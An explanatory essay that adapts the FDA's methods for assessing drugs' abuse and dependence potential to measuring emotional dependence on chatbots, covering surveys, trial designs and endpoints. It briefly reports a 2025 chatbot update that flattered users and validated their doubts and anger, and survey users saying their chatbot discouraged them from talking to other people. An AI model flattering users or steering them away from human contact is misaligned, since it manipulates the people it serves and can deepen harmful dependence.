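# Measuring the dependence liability of conversational AI before and after release

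## What dependence liability means for drugs and for chatbots

Dependence liability is the tendency of a product, under stated conditions of use, to cause dependence in its users. Drug regulators estimate it before they approve a medicine that acts on the brain, and they keep monitoring it once the medicine is on sale. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now raise a similar problem. Some people turn to them for comfort and company, and clinicians, lawmakers and chatbot companies worry that a few of these people come to need the chatbot in a way that harms them. A company about to release a new model, or a regulator examining one already released, needs a way to tell whether it makes some users dependent.

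### The terms drug regulators use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its guidance for companies seeking approval, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), defines drug abuse as taking a drug on purpose, even once, for a psychological or physiological effect unrelated to treatment. Such effects include euphoria, hallucinations, altered thinking and changes in mood. Abuse potential is the likelihood that people will use a particular brain-active drug in this way.

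Dependence can be physical or psychological. Physical dependence develops as the body adapts to repeated use, and it causes withdrawal signs and symptoms when a person stops the drug abruptly or cuts the dose sharply. Psychological dependence is impaired control over use. The FDA attributes it either to the drug's rewarding properties, meaning pleasant sensations that make further use more likely, or to the distress a person feels without the drug. The FDA treats this state as close to addiction, though researchers dispute whether that term fits chatbots. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated use, so a person needs more of the drug to get the original effect.

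Antidepressants can produce physical dependence or tolerance after long use, and so can beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart conditions, but the FDA does not associate either with abuse. A patient who feels ill after abruptly stopping an antidepressant is in withdrawal, but that alone doesn't show whether people would seek the drug out for pleasure. However, the FDA adds that if a drug is also rewarding, its capacity to cause physical dependence or tolerance may affect its overall abuse potential.

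Only some of these terms apply to chatbots. Abuse potential depends on distinguishing treatment from other use, and a general-purpose chatbot has no approved purpose, so someone who talks to ChatGPT for company is not misusing it. Physical dependence, as the FDA defines it, requires the body to adapt to a drug. Psychological dependence applies almost unchanged, because impaired control, reward and distress in the product's absence can all occur without a drug.

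Emotional dependence is psychological dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that harms the user's relationships, wellbeing or ability to meet obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the term emotional reliance and makes much the same distinction between healthy engagement and signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

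Enjoyment is a poor guide to dependence liability. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from psychology between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually move together, but a person sometimes keeps seeking an experience that pleases them less and less. A satisfaction rating collected after one conversation measures liking at best.

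### A property of the product, a state of the person

Liability belongs to the product and dependence to the person. Suppose two sisters use the same chatbot every night. One drops it without a thought when she moves house, while the other starts cancelling plans so that she can keep talking to it. Only the second sister is dependent, but the chatbot's liability is a single figure that covers them both: roughly, how many people like her the product creates among those who use it. One can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

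L = P(dependence | product, conditions) − P(dependence | comparison, conditions)

The conditions include who the users are, how often and for how long they use the product, and which settings they use. If L is 0.002, the product accounts for two extra dependent people per thousand users, compared with the baseline on the right-hand side.

The subtraction matters because people who take up chatbots for company may already differ from everyone else. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led to the AI use, the AI use had led to loneliness, or something else explained both. A plain count of dependent users would likewise not show whether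 chatbots had caused the dependence.

Three other habits are easy to confuse with emotional dependence:

- **Frequent use.** A programmer opens a chatbot forty times a day to fix code and forgets about it at six o'clock.
- **Practical reliance.** A shopkeeper has stopped writing letters to suppliers without a chatbot's help and would struggle if the service closed, but would miss the letters and not the company.
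- **Ordinary fondness.** A widower chats with a bot about football most evenings, calls it a friend, and skips it when his daughter visits.

In a case of emotional dependence, by contrast, a student means to stop talking to the chatbot at midnight but goes on until four most nights, no longer answers friends' messages, and panics when the service is down.

Most survey questions do not distinguish between these people. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 4% of US adults use chatbots "almost constantly", but that group could include many programmers. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about attachment directly in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 31% called their chatbot a friend. Asked how they would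 feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. People might miss a chatbot a lot simply because they are fond of it. Only 6% said that their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. That is closer to evidence of harm, but it does not show whether users talked to other people less as a result.

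OpenAI estimates from its own traffic that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate is imprecise because these conversations are rare and hard to detect, and because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. Heightened attachment is also a wider category than dependence.

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

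Even a small liability can harm many people if enough are exposed. Published figures for emotional use of chatbots range from 4% to about a third, mostly because pollsters asked different groups different questions.

In February 2026, about half of US adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 10% of all adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. These groups may overlap, so adding the percentages could count some people twice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

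The Elon survey of May 2026 found a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users. But its definition includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves in the past six months, and two-thirds of that 27% had done so. A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

Before a trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults in Britain, chosen to match the census, about their use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The participants were willing to spend a month talking to an AI model, so they may be keener on AI than the average adult.

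Use is heavier among young people and people in distress. Gault reports that 33% of Gallup's young respondents used AI as a companion. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share is almost half. A trial that recruits only contented volunteers could therefore miss many of the people whose use matters most.

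The figures also bear on which products need testing. The FDA does not require an abuse assessment for every drug; it first asks whether the drug acts on the central nervous system. A similar screen for chatbots would leave out most of the use if it selected only apps sold as companions, such as Replika. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used AI designed for companionship. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, also finds no meaningful distinction between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design features.

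### How a chatbot reaches the public

OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals concern accuracy or safety, while others reflect human preferences, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

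Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has staff talk to the model, checks its safety and tries it on a small number of users. For a big launch it also publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety testing. These steps did not stop the release in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The automated tests had looked good, the trial users had liked the update, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not then cover emotional reliance. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

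In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The test consists of difficult conversations, and OpenAI scores whether the model's replies break its policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The test does not measure how users change over, say, a month of talking to the model, so a model could pass every item while its dependence liability stayed unknown. OpenAI also monitors live use. In the GPT-5.1 system card, it contrasts these measurements, which can detect shifts in users' behaviour, with pre-release tests built from near-worst-case conversations.

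### What corresponds to what

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the terms "dose" and "exposure" from pharmacology and gave both a concrete meaning. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, which includes behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Varying the strength of this direction with a multiplier from −1 to +1 made the model warmer or colder in small steps, and a multiplier of zero left the model unchanged. In a check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier. The other drug-trial terms have looser counterparts.

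| In a drug study | Nearest counterpart for a chatbot | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose: the amount of drug taken | The strength of a behaviour such as warmth | No natural unit |
| Exposure: how often and for how long a person takes the drug | How often and how long a person meets the behaviour; five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Outside a trial, users choose their own hours |
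| Placebo: an inert copy of the drug | A colder model, a neutral topic or a single session | Each has effects of its own |
| Positive control: a drug already known to produce the effect | No agreed product; a model tuned to seek a relationship is a candidate | No chatbot has an accepted rate of dependence |
| Withdrawal: symptoms after stopping | Distress when conversations end or a company removes a model | Ordinary sadness at a loss looks similar |
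| Adverse event: an unwanted occurrence during or after use, whatever its cause | The same, for example lost sleep or a neglected friendship | JCOTS finds that incident reporting is lacking |

The largest mismatch between drugs and chatbots is that chatbots change after release. A tablet sold ten years after its trial contains the same drug as the tablets in the trial, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and by the end of the month the card also covered two more models and a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Models across the industry are also becoming more relationship-seeking, which is like a rising dose. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found an increase of almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. An estimate of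 liability therefore needs a model version and a date, and a month-long trial may end after the model it is testing has left the market.

A chatbot also has no inert placebo, because any conversation affects the person having it. When Kirk and colleagues steered a model away from relationships, participants found it slightly more engaging with each session. Giving the comparison group no chatbot would avoid this problem, but then participants would know which group they were in, and their expectations could affect their answers. So the right-hand side of the formula for L usually contains another active product. A trial that compares two chatbots can show that a warm model creates more dependence than a cool one, but not whether the cool one creates more than no chatbot would.

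Lastly, users shape their own dose. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their bot how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. Kirk and colleagues controlled warmth by altering the model's internal activity, partly because participants could more easily have overridden a written instruction to be warm or cold. Daily life lacks that control. In records of ordinary use, the warmest settings may belong to the people who were already most attached, so a link between warmth and dependence would be hard to interpret. A company also can't assume that a user who turns the warmth down is safer, because attachment in the trial was highest with moderately warm models, and someone who tones down a very warm one may land near that peak.

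## How a drug is tested for abuse potential before approval

Researchers in a drug study control who takes the drug, how much and when, whereas chatbot users set their own dose. The FDA's 2017 guidance describes how a company can use the researchers' control to estimate a drug's abuse potential. The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose other methods. But if a drug has potential for abuse, federal regulations require the company to analyse the risk in its application for approval and to propose how the law should control the drug.

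The procedure is designed to answer four questions. Does the drug act on the brain? If so, do animals respond to it as they do to known drugs of abuse? Do the results so far warrant a study in recreational drug users? And does the evidence as a whole show enough abuse potential to justify legal control?

### Brain activity

Companies first check whether the drug can pass from the blood into the brain, and test in the laboratory whether it or its main breakdown products bind to any of several dozen sites there, including the receptors on which opioids and cannabis act. If the drug is active in the brain, the FDA will probably require a full assessment, even if the drug binds to none of the sites already linked with abuse. This is because a drug that works in a new way may have a previously unrecognised kind of abuse potential.

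Companies run most of the later studies only after mid-stage trials in patients have established which dose works. A company that runs them earlier and then changes its dose may have to repeat them. Recreational users often take several times the medical dose, so in most animal tests researchers aim for blood levels equal to those from the highest therapeutic dose and for levels at least two to three times higher.

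### Three animal tests and their blind spots

Self-administration tests measure whether a drug is reinforcing, meaning that an animal that has had it will work to get more. Researchers first teach a rat to press a bar for food and gradually raise the number of presses required from one to ten. They then replace the food with an intravenous dose of a drug that people already abuse. They check that the rat does not keep pressing for the vehicle, the inactive liquid that carries the drug. Once the rat presses steadily for the known drug, they replace that drug with the new one, in doses small enough that the rat can keep pressing without overdosing or becoming sated right away. If rats press far more for the new drug than for the vehicle, people will probably find it rewarding too.

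Researchers often call this test the gold standard of animal tests, according to *MME calculations and Abuse liability considerations*, a talk by Reissig of the FDA's Controlled Substance Staff. Reissig adds that it is better at showing whether a drug is reinforcing than at ranking drugs. *Abuse potential studies*, from NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce animal testing, describes a review of more than 500 papers on 71 drugs. The rat results agreed with at least one indicator of abuse liability in humans for 64 of the drugs (90%).

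That figure calls for some caution because one of the indicators was a drug's legal status, which regulators had decided partly on this kind of evidence. In *A translational pharmacology approach to understanding the predictive value of abuse potential assessments*, Horton, Potter and Mead (2013) compared each test across 100 compounds with people's reports of how the drug felt as well as with its legal status, because factors other than pharmacology can affect legal status.

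Self-administration tests can miss drugs that people use for pleasure. Animals do not usually work to obtain hallucinogens that act like LSD, and they take cannabinoids only under limited conditions. The FDA allows a company with a similar drug to argue that the test is inappropriate.

In a conditioned place preference test, researchers give an animal the drug on one side of a cage and the vehicle on the other, then see which side it prefers. A preference for the drug's side suggests that the drug was pleasant, but the animal has done nothing to obtain it, so the test measures reward but not reinforcement. The FDA considers the test less sensitive and less reliable than self-administration, though it names no class of drugs that the test misses. The lower sensitivity means that the test could miss a weakly rewarding drug.

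Drug discrimination measures whether a new drug feels like a known one. An animal learns to press one lever after a dose of a known drug, such as amphetamine, and another after a dose with no drug in it, and earns food for choosing correctly. When it is right more than 80% of the time, researchers give it the new drug and let it press ten times. If it presses the amphetamine lever about eight times or more, the new drug feels like amphetamine to it. The FDA treats 60% to 80% of presses on that lever as a sign of some similarity.

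This test misses drugs that produce a similar effect through a different brain mechanism, because the animal recognises the particular mechanism. *Discriminating evidence* (Heal, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed decades of results. Animals trained to recognise THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, responded only to drugs that activate the same receptor, and not to alcohol, opioids or sedatives. Animals trained to recognise the sedative lorazepam did not respond to barbiturates, which act on the same receptor at a different site.

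The test can also give false positives. Animals trained to recognize amphetamine respond to some drugs that mimic dopamine as if they were amphetamine, yet these drugs have posed no abuse risk in practice, possibly because they make people sick and rats cannot vomit. For drugs with new mechanisms, FDA staff have suggested training animals to recognize the new drug and then testing them with known drugs, but Heal and colleagues found no published research to support this.

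The FDA also expects a test of physical dependence, in which researchers give animals the drug for at least four weeks, stop abruptly and watch for withdrawal signs for at least a week. In each of these tests, a known drug of abuse serves as the positive control and must produce a clearly different result from the vehicle, the inactive substance used to deliver the drug. Otherwise, a lack of response to the new drug might only mean that the experiment could not detect one.

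### Deciding whether to test people

A drug can be sent for a human study of abuse potential if animals behave on it as they do on known drugs of abuse, identify it as similar to one, or find it rewarding. Reports of effects such as euphoria or hallucinations in ordinary clinical trials can also lead to a human study. The FDA reads these reports in context, so sleepiness from a sleeping pill would not by itself raise concern.

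Without any such sign, the FDA is unlikely to recommend a human study, so a drug whose abuse potential the animal tests miss could go without one unless trial participants report something unusual. The animal results matter even more in Europe, where regulators do not require a human study.

### The human abuse potential study

The participants are healthy adults, usually aged 18 to 55, who have recently and repeatedly taken drugs of the same class for pleasure. They must not currently be dependent on any drug except caffeine or nicotine, or be in treatment or recovery. Reissig notes that experienced users know how such drugs feel and can tolerate them, whereas newcomers may find the effects unpleasant. The FDA advises against using newcomers because nobody has shown that their responses accurately indicate a drug's abuse potential.

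Before the main study, each volunteer goes through a qualification phase, taking a placebo on one occasion and the positive control on another, usually without knowing which is which. After each, the volunteer rates it from 0 (strong disliking) to 100 (strong liking), with 50 as neutral. To continue, a volunteer must score the placebo between 40 and 60, and the positive control outside that range and at least 15 points away from the placebo. For example, a volunteer who scores the placebo 50 and the control 78 qualifies, but one who scores them 50 and 62 does not, because the scores are only 12 points apart. A volunteer who scores the placebo 66 is excluded regardless of how they score the control.

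The qualification phase excludes people who report pleasure from anything and people who can't feel the drug. It can exclude many volunteers. In a study of lemborexant, a sleep drug, 107 volunteers failed to qualify and 39 took part (Moline, Asakura and colleagues, 2023, *The abuse potential of lemborexant, a dual orexin receptor antagonist*). Of the 107, 42 could not tell one or both of the comparison drugs from a placebo.

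In the treatment phase, every participant receives every treatment once, on separate occasions. The treatments are a placebo, the positive control at one or two strengths, and the new drug at three or more strengths, the largest being two or three times the highest therapeutic dose if that is safe. Neither participants nor staff know which treatment is which, and everyone swallows the same number of tablets and capsules each time. Researchers vary the order with a Williams square, a set of sequences in which each treatment follows every other equally often, so that lingering effects of earlier treatments don't favor any one treatment. Between sessions they wait for the drug to leave the body, which typically takes about five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half the drug). Because researchers compare each person's responses across treatments, a few dozen participants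 can be enough.

Participants rate how much they like the drug at that moment, typically every half hour for the first few hours and then less often up to 24 hours. The primary endpoint is the highest score each person gives. Hours later and again the next day, participants answer secondary questions, including whether they would take the drug again, on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely so".

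The "take drug again" rating is a closer measure of wanting than peak liking is, though it records what people say they intend to do, not what they later do. To make the answer more concrete, *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, crossover study to evaluate the human abuse liability* of the drug solriamfetol asked participants, about a day after taking it, to make a series of hypothetical choices between another dose and a sum of money. A poster on the website of ISCTM (2025), a society for clinical trial methods, suggests replacing liking with "take drug again" as the primary endpoint for psychedelics, whose effects can be both intense and unpleasant.

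### Three comparisons and the burden of proof

Let C, T and P stand for the average peak liking after the positive control, the test drug and the placebo. The FDA recommends three statistical tests, each with a margin, written δ, that the company fixes and justifies in advance:

- **Does the study work?** The company must show that C − P > δ₁, where δ₁ is greater than zero.
- **Do people like the test drug less than the control?** It must show that C − T > δ₂, where δ₂ is zero or more.
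- **Is the test drug close to placebo?** It must show that T − P < δ₃, where δ₃ is greater than zero.

Suppose the margins are 15, 0 and 11 points. In an invented study of 40 people, the average score is 52 on placebo, 82 on the control, and 54, 57 and 61 on the low, middle and high doses of the new drug. If each difference between averages has a standard error (a measure of its imprecision) of 2 points, researchers running a one-sided test at the 5% level must allow about 3.4 points for chance, always in the direction that counts against the company.

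| Comparison | Difference | After allowing for chance | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control − placebo | 30 | At least 26.6 | Above 15 | Pass |
| Control − high dose | 21 | At least 17.6 | Above 0 | Pass |
| Low dose − placebo | 2 | At most 5.4 | Below 11 | Pass |
| Middle dose − placebo | 5 | At most 8.4 | Below 11 | Pass |
| High dose − placebo | 9 | At most 12.4 | Below 11 | Fail |

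The low and middle doses differ from the control by more than the high dose does, so they pass that comparison too. The high dose's observed difference from placebo, 9 points, is inside the margin, but the dose fails that comparison because the data are also compatible with a difference of 12, which is outside it. With four times as many participants, the standard error would halve, the upper limit would fall to about 10.7, and the same 9-point difference would pass.

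The FDA reverses the usual burden of proof by having researchers presume that a new drug has abuse potential similar to the positive control's. The company must produce data strong enough to reject that presumption. When a company tests whether a medicine works, the analysis assumes that it doesn't, so a small or careless trial usually works against the company. If researchers also assumed that a drug had no abuse potential, a small or careless study would usually fail to show otherwise, and the drug would look safe. The drug must pass at every dose tested, so testing more doses gives it more ways to fail, and the FDA recommends no statistical correction for the number of comparisons.

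The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a company reports "no significant increase" in emotional dependence after a small trial, that is weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't increase dependence. To meet the FDA's standard, the company would have to show that any increase was smaller than a margin it had set before the trial.

### A worked case: esmethadone

Shram, Henningfield and colleagues (2023) used margins of 15, 0 and 11 in two studies of a possible antidepressant, reported in *The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017) has no meaningful abuse potential*. They took the margin of 11 from a meta-analysis of eight earlier human abuse potential studies. One of the two studies used the opioid oxycodone as the positive control, and 47 people completed every treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Relmada Therapeutics, which was developing the drug.

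| Average score | Placebo | 25 mg (therapeutic dose) | 75 mg | 150 mg | Oxycodone 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak liking | 52.7 | 54.2 | 58.7 | 64.9 | 83.2 |
| Take drug again | 51.1 | 52.6 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 76.1 |

At 150 mg, average liking was 12.2 points above placebo, outside the margin of 11. Because the scores were lopsided, Shram and colleagues followed their analysis plan and tested the median difference instead, which was 7 points and passed (p = 0.036). The median describes the participant in the middle of the group, but a quarter of participants rated the 150 mg dose at least 23 points above placebo.

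Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the study's purpose. Dependence usually affects a minority of users. If a chatbot made two users in a thousand dependent, the median user would show no sign of it, so the median would be a poor measure for detecting dependence.

The other study, with 51 people, compared esmethadone with ketamine and also included a large dose of dextromethorphan, a cough medicine sold without a prescription in the United States. Dextromethorphan failed the comparison with placebo, with an average peak liking of 68.4 against 50.9 for placebo. People liked its peak effect more than they wanted to take it again. It scored 55.2 on "take drug again", against 48.8 for placebo, and nearly three-quarters of those who took it had side effects.

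### Watching what happens when people stop

Peak liking does not measure withdrawal, so the FDA usually relies on patients already taking the drug in an efficacy trial to assess it. At the end of the trial, researchers stop the drug, preferably abruptly, and monitor the patients for at least five half-lives, by which time about 3% of the amount present when the drug was stopped is left in the body. The minimum is two and a half days for a drug with a half-life of 12 hours and about seven weeks for one with a half-life of ten days.

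Patients may keep a diary, rate their mood and fill in questionnaires about the withdrawal symptoms typical of the drug's class. Researchers can also track symptoms of the original illness, because a patient whose anxiety returns may be relapsing rather than going through withdrawal. If stopping suddenly could endanger patients, for instance by bringing back seizures, the FDA may recommend a separate study in healthy volunteers.

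This drug-free period can reveal physical dependence and perhaps some distress at the drug's absence. It reveals much less about impaired control, because the researchers stop the drug and don't learn whether patients could have stopped on their own. A similar period at the end of a chatbot trial would have the same limitation. Because a chatbot has no half-life, the length of the period would also have to be set some other way.

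### The scheduling recommendation

US law divides controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Approved medicines with abuse potential go into Schedules II to V, with the strictest restrictions in Schedule II. The FDA's staff weigh eight factors set by law, including the drug's pharmacology, the pattern of its abuse, the risk to public health and its "psychic or physiological dependence liability". The National Institute on Drug Abuse can comment, and the health department sends a recommendation to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which decides. Under a 2015 law, the approval of a new drug that needs scheduling cannot take effect until the DEA issues a rule placing the drug in a schedule.

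A finding of high abuse potential seldom keeps a useful medicine off the market. Oxycodone, for example, is sold as a Schedule II drug. The test results determine how tightly the law restricts a drug and what its label must say about abuse, dependence and the patients most at risk.

### How well liking predicts abuse

*Mind the gap! Addressing unresolved aspects of abuse potential evaluation and scheduling* (Heal, Gosden and Smith, 2025) reports that the FDA considers the human study the most predictive test available before a drug goes on sale. The best direct figure for its accuracy comes from *Identification of Optimal Measures of Human Abuse Potential* (Shram, Levy-Cooperman and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 19 studies with 570 recreational users. It found a correlation of 0.52 between how strongly people liked each drug and the abuse-related adverse events reported after it went on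 sale. Differences in liking therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the reports (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

The correlation is useful but modest, and both measures have weaknesses. Adverse event reports record abuse unevenly. Shram and colleagues also used active controls, which researchers choose because people are known to like them. The correlation therefore shows how well liking ranks such drugs, but may not show how well it separates a risky new drug from a harmless one.

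When assessments of new kinds of drug are wrong, they seem mostly to overestimate the risk of abuse. Monkeys did not work to obtain doses of lemborexant, rats did not mistake it for the sleeping pill zolpidem, and no insomnia patient on a therapeutic dose reported euphoria. Yet recreational users of sedatives liked it more than placebo at every dose, and their ratings of it did not differ significantly from their ratings of zolpidem. The DEA put it in Schedule IV alongside most other prescription sleeping drugs. Moline and colleagues argue that this overstates the risk, because online discussions and adverse event reports suggest very little abuse of suvorexant, a similar drug that has been on sale longer.

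In *Abuse potential assessment of novel central nervous system active and psychedelic substances*, a panel of specialists (Henningfield, Comer and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard methods are generally reliable for many kinds of drug but tend to overestimate the abuse potential of some new ones, which has led to overly strict scheduling. They warn that this also harms the public by limiting access to medicines and discouraging companies from developing safer ones.

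There are reasons to discount these arguments a little. Several of the lemborexant researchers worked for Eisai, the company that sells it, and Henningfield co-wrote the esmethadone and lemborexant papers as well as the panel's. Scheduling may itself have kept abuse low by making the drugs harder to get. Abuse also depends on how many people are exposed to a drug. Moline and colleagues acknowledge that the painkiller tapentadol, another drug that people liked in the laboratory but seldom abused outside it, had a smaller market share than other opioids. The opposite error also occurs, in which doctors recognise a drug's capacity to cause dependence only after years of use.

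### What a single dose leaves out

A single dose is enough to study abuse as the FDA defines it, because taking a drug even once for its effect counts as abuse. But dependence develops with repeated use, so someone who takes each dose once, days apart, has no chance to build up tolerance, take more than they intended, or try to stop and fail. And as Reissig points out, no biological marker or laboratory test can diagnose or measure addiction.

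The choice of participants adds to the problem. Shram and colleagues recruited recreational drug users and excluded anyone who had ever been dependent on drugs or alcohol. These volunteers can judge well whether a drug is enjoyable, but they may be more resistant to dependence than the general public, so their ratings cannot be used to estimate how many first-time users would lose control after three months.

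Healthy volunteers also have no symptoms for the drug to relieve. A person with insomnia may come to depend on a pill that gives no pleasure, because the nights without it are so bad. A lonely person could come to depend on a chatbot in the same way. In a direct copy of the human abuse potential study, researchers would recruit regular users of companion apps, give each of them one session with each of several chatbots in random order, and compare their highest enjoyment ratings. Some chatbot trials have borrowed parts of this design, such as random assignment and graded doses, but they had to run for weeks to find out whether people's attachment changed.

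## What to measure in people who use chatbots

In a chatbot trial that runs for weeks, researchers can use several endpoints, which are outcomes they name before the study begins and then judge it by. The possible endpoints, each of which can mislead, are liking, wanting, loss of control, escalating use, distress on separation, displacement of human contact, and harm to work, sleep or health.

### Liking and wanting

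Researchers measure liking by asking people how much they enjoyed a conversation. A good product and a habit-forming one can both score high, and a low score does not rule out dependence. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory to explain why people with addictions keep seeking drugs they no longer enjoy much. According to the theory, repeated doses make the brain's dopamine systems respond more strongly to the drug and to cues that accompany it, such as a place or a time of day, and this response produces wanting. Liking depends on partly separate brain systems that are not sensitised in this way, so wanting can grow while liking stays level or falls. The sensitisation can persist long after withdrawal ends, which would explain why a cue can trigger a relapse months later.

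Robinson and Berridge were writing about drugs, and it is still unclear whether conversation can sensitise the same systems. But their theory gives a good reason to score liking and wanting separately. Suppose that over eight weeks a group's average liking falls from 70 to 55 while its average wish for another conversation rises from 50 to 65. The average of the two scores would be 60 at both times, so it would not show either change.

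One way to measure how much people want to talk to a chatbot is to offer them a choice between an evening's conversation and money. The researcher raises the offer from £1 to £2 to £4 and notes the sum at which they give up the conversation. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) describes a study of young adults in Bogotá in which using generative AI was a stronger reward than money under certain conditions. That result covers every use of generative AI, and a programmer with a deadline might refuse £50 for reasons unrelated to company. The choice also depends on how much a person needs the money.

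Going back to the chatbot unprompted is more direct evidence of wanting, but trials often tell participants to use it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked their active group for at least ten minutes a day and paid them with gift cards. The minutes logged in such trials partly reflect compliance with the instructions. Use in the weeks after the instructions end is better evidence of wanting.

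### Loss of control and escalating use

Loss of control is a gap between what people mean to do and what they do. Questionnaires measure it with items such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT". Researchers can also ask people each Sunday how much they intend to use the chatbot in the coming week, then compare their answers with the usage logs. This method relies less on memory than a questionnaire does, but people may exceed their intended use for a good reason, such as a bereavement.

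Failed attempts to stop are stronger evidence of dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who kept deleting the app and downloading it again. But researchers should record attempts as well as failures, because a person who has never tried to cut down has never failed, and three failures in three attempts mean something different from three in thirty.

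Tolerance is harder to establish. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists it as one of six components of behavioural addiction, along with salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification (the person uses the activity to change how they feel), withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Studies of online posts differ on whether chatbot users show tolerance. Shen and colleagues' table of symptoms has no entry for it, but Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of 318 posts by teenagers that found all six components and counted escalating use as tolerance.

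Drug researchers use "tolerance" to mean that the same dose has less effect over time, so escalating use alone doesn't demonstrate it. Someone's daily use may double because they have discovered that the chatbot can also plan meals. A study would need to show that the same conversation now brings less relief, for example by asking people to rate their mood before and after a fixed ten minutes in week 1 and again in week 8. Stable use can be misleading too. Daily use barely changed over the four weeks of Fang and colleagues' trial, but it averaged only 5.3 minutes, so most people may just have been meeting the five-minute requirement.

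### Distress on separation

Questionnaires usually ask people to imagine losing the chatbot. One common item is "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT", but a shopkeeper who relies on it to write letters could agree as readily as someone who relies on it for comfort. Asking what the person would miss helps to distinguish the two. People may also predict their feelings badly, so their reactions to a real interruption are more informative. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (2026) recommends that longer studies record reactions to temporary unavailability and whether people try to handle their feelings without AI.

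Researchers could arrange a two-day pause in chatbot use, but *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that participants who lose a chatbot at the end of a study may grieve for it. De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard, distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment and thinks the latter may arise when a companion responds inconsistently. If so, repeated pauses could create some of the anxiety that researchers are trying to measure. One announced pause late in the study would be safer.

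Someone who feels sad during a pause in chatbot use may simply be fond of the chatbot. It would be more worrying if they couldn't sleep or work during the pause, or broke it after agreeing to it.

### Lost company and other harm

Loneliness needs a separate measure from isolation because it is a feeling rather than a fact about how a person lives. Fang and colleagues scored loneliness from 1 to 4 with an eight-item questionnaire, the ULS-8, and social contact, including with family and friends, from 0 to 5. In their trial, average loneliness fell slightly, which looks like a benefit, but average contact with people also fell, which looks like displacement by the chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change.

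A fall in contact with other people may be welcome, as when someone stops seeing a friend who bullied them. A person who saw nobody at the start cannot see fewer people, so a contact score would show no displacement in some of the loneliest users. Asking people whom they turned to the last time they were upset would reveal whether the chatbot had replaced someone or whether they had nobody to turn to before.

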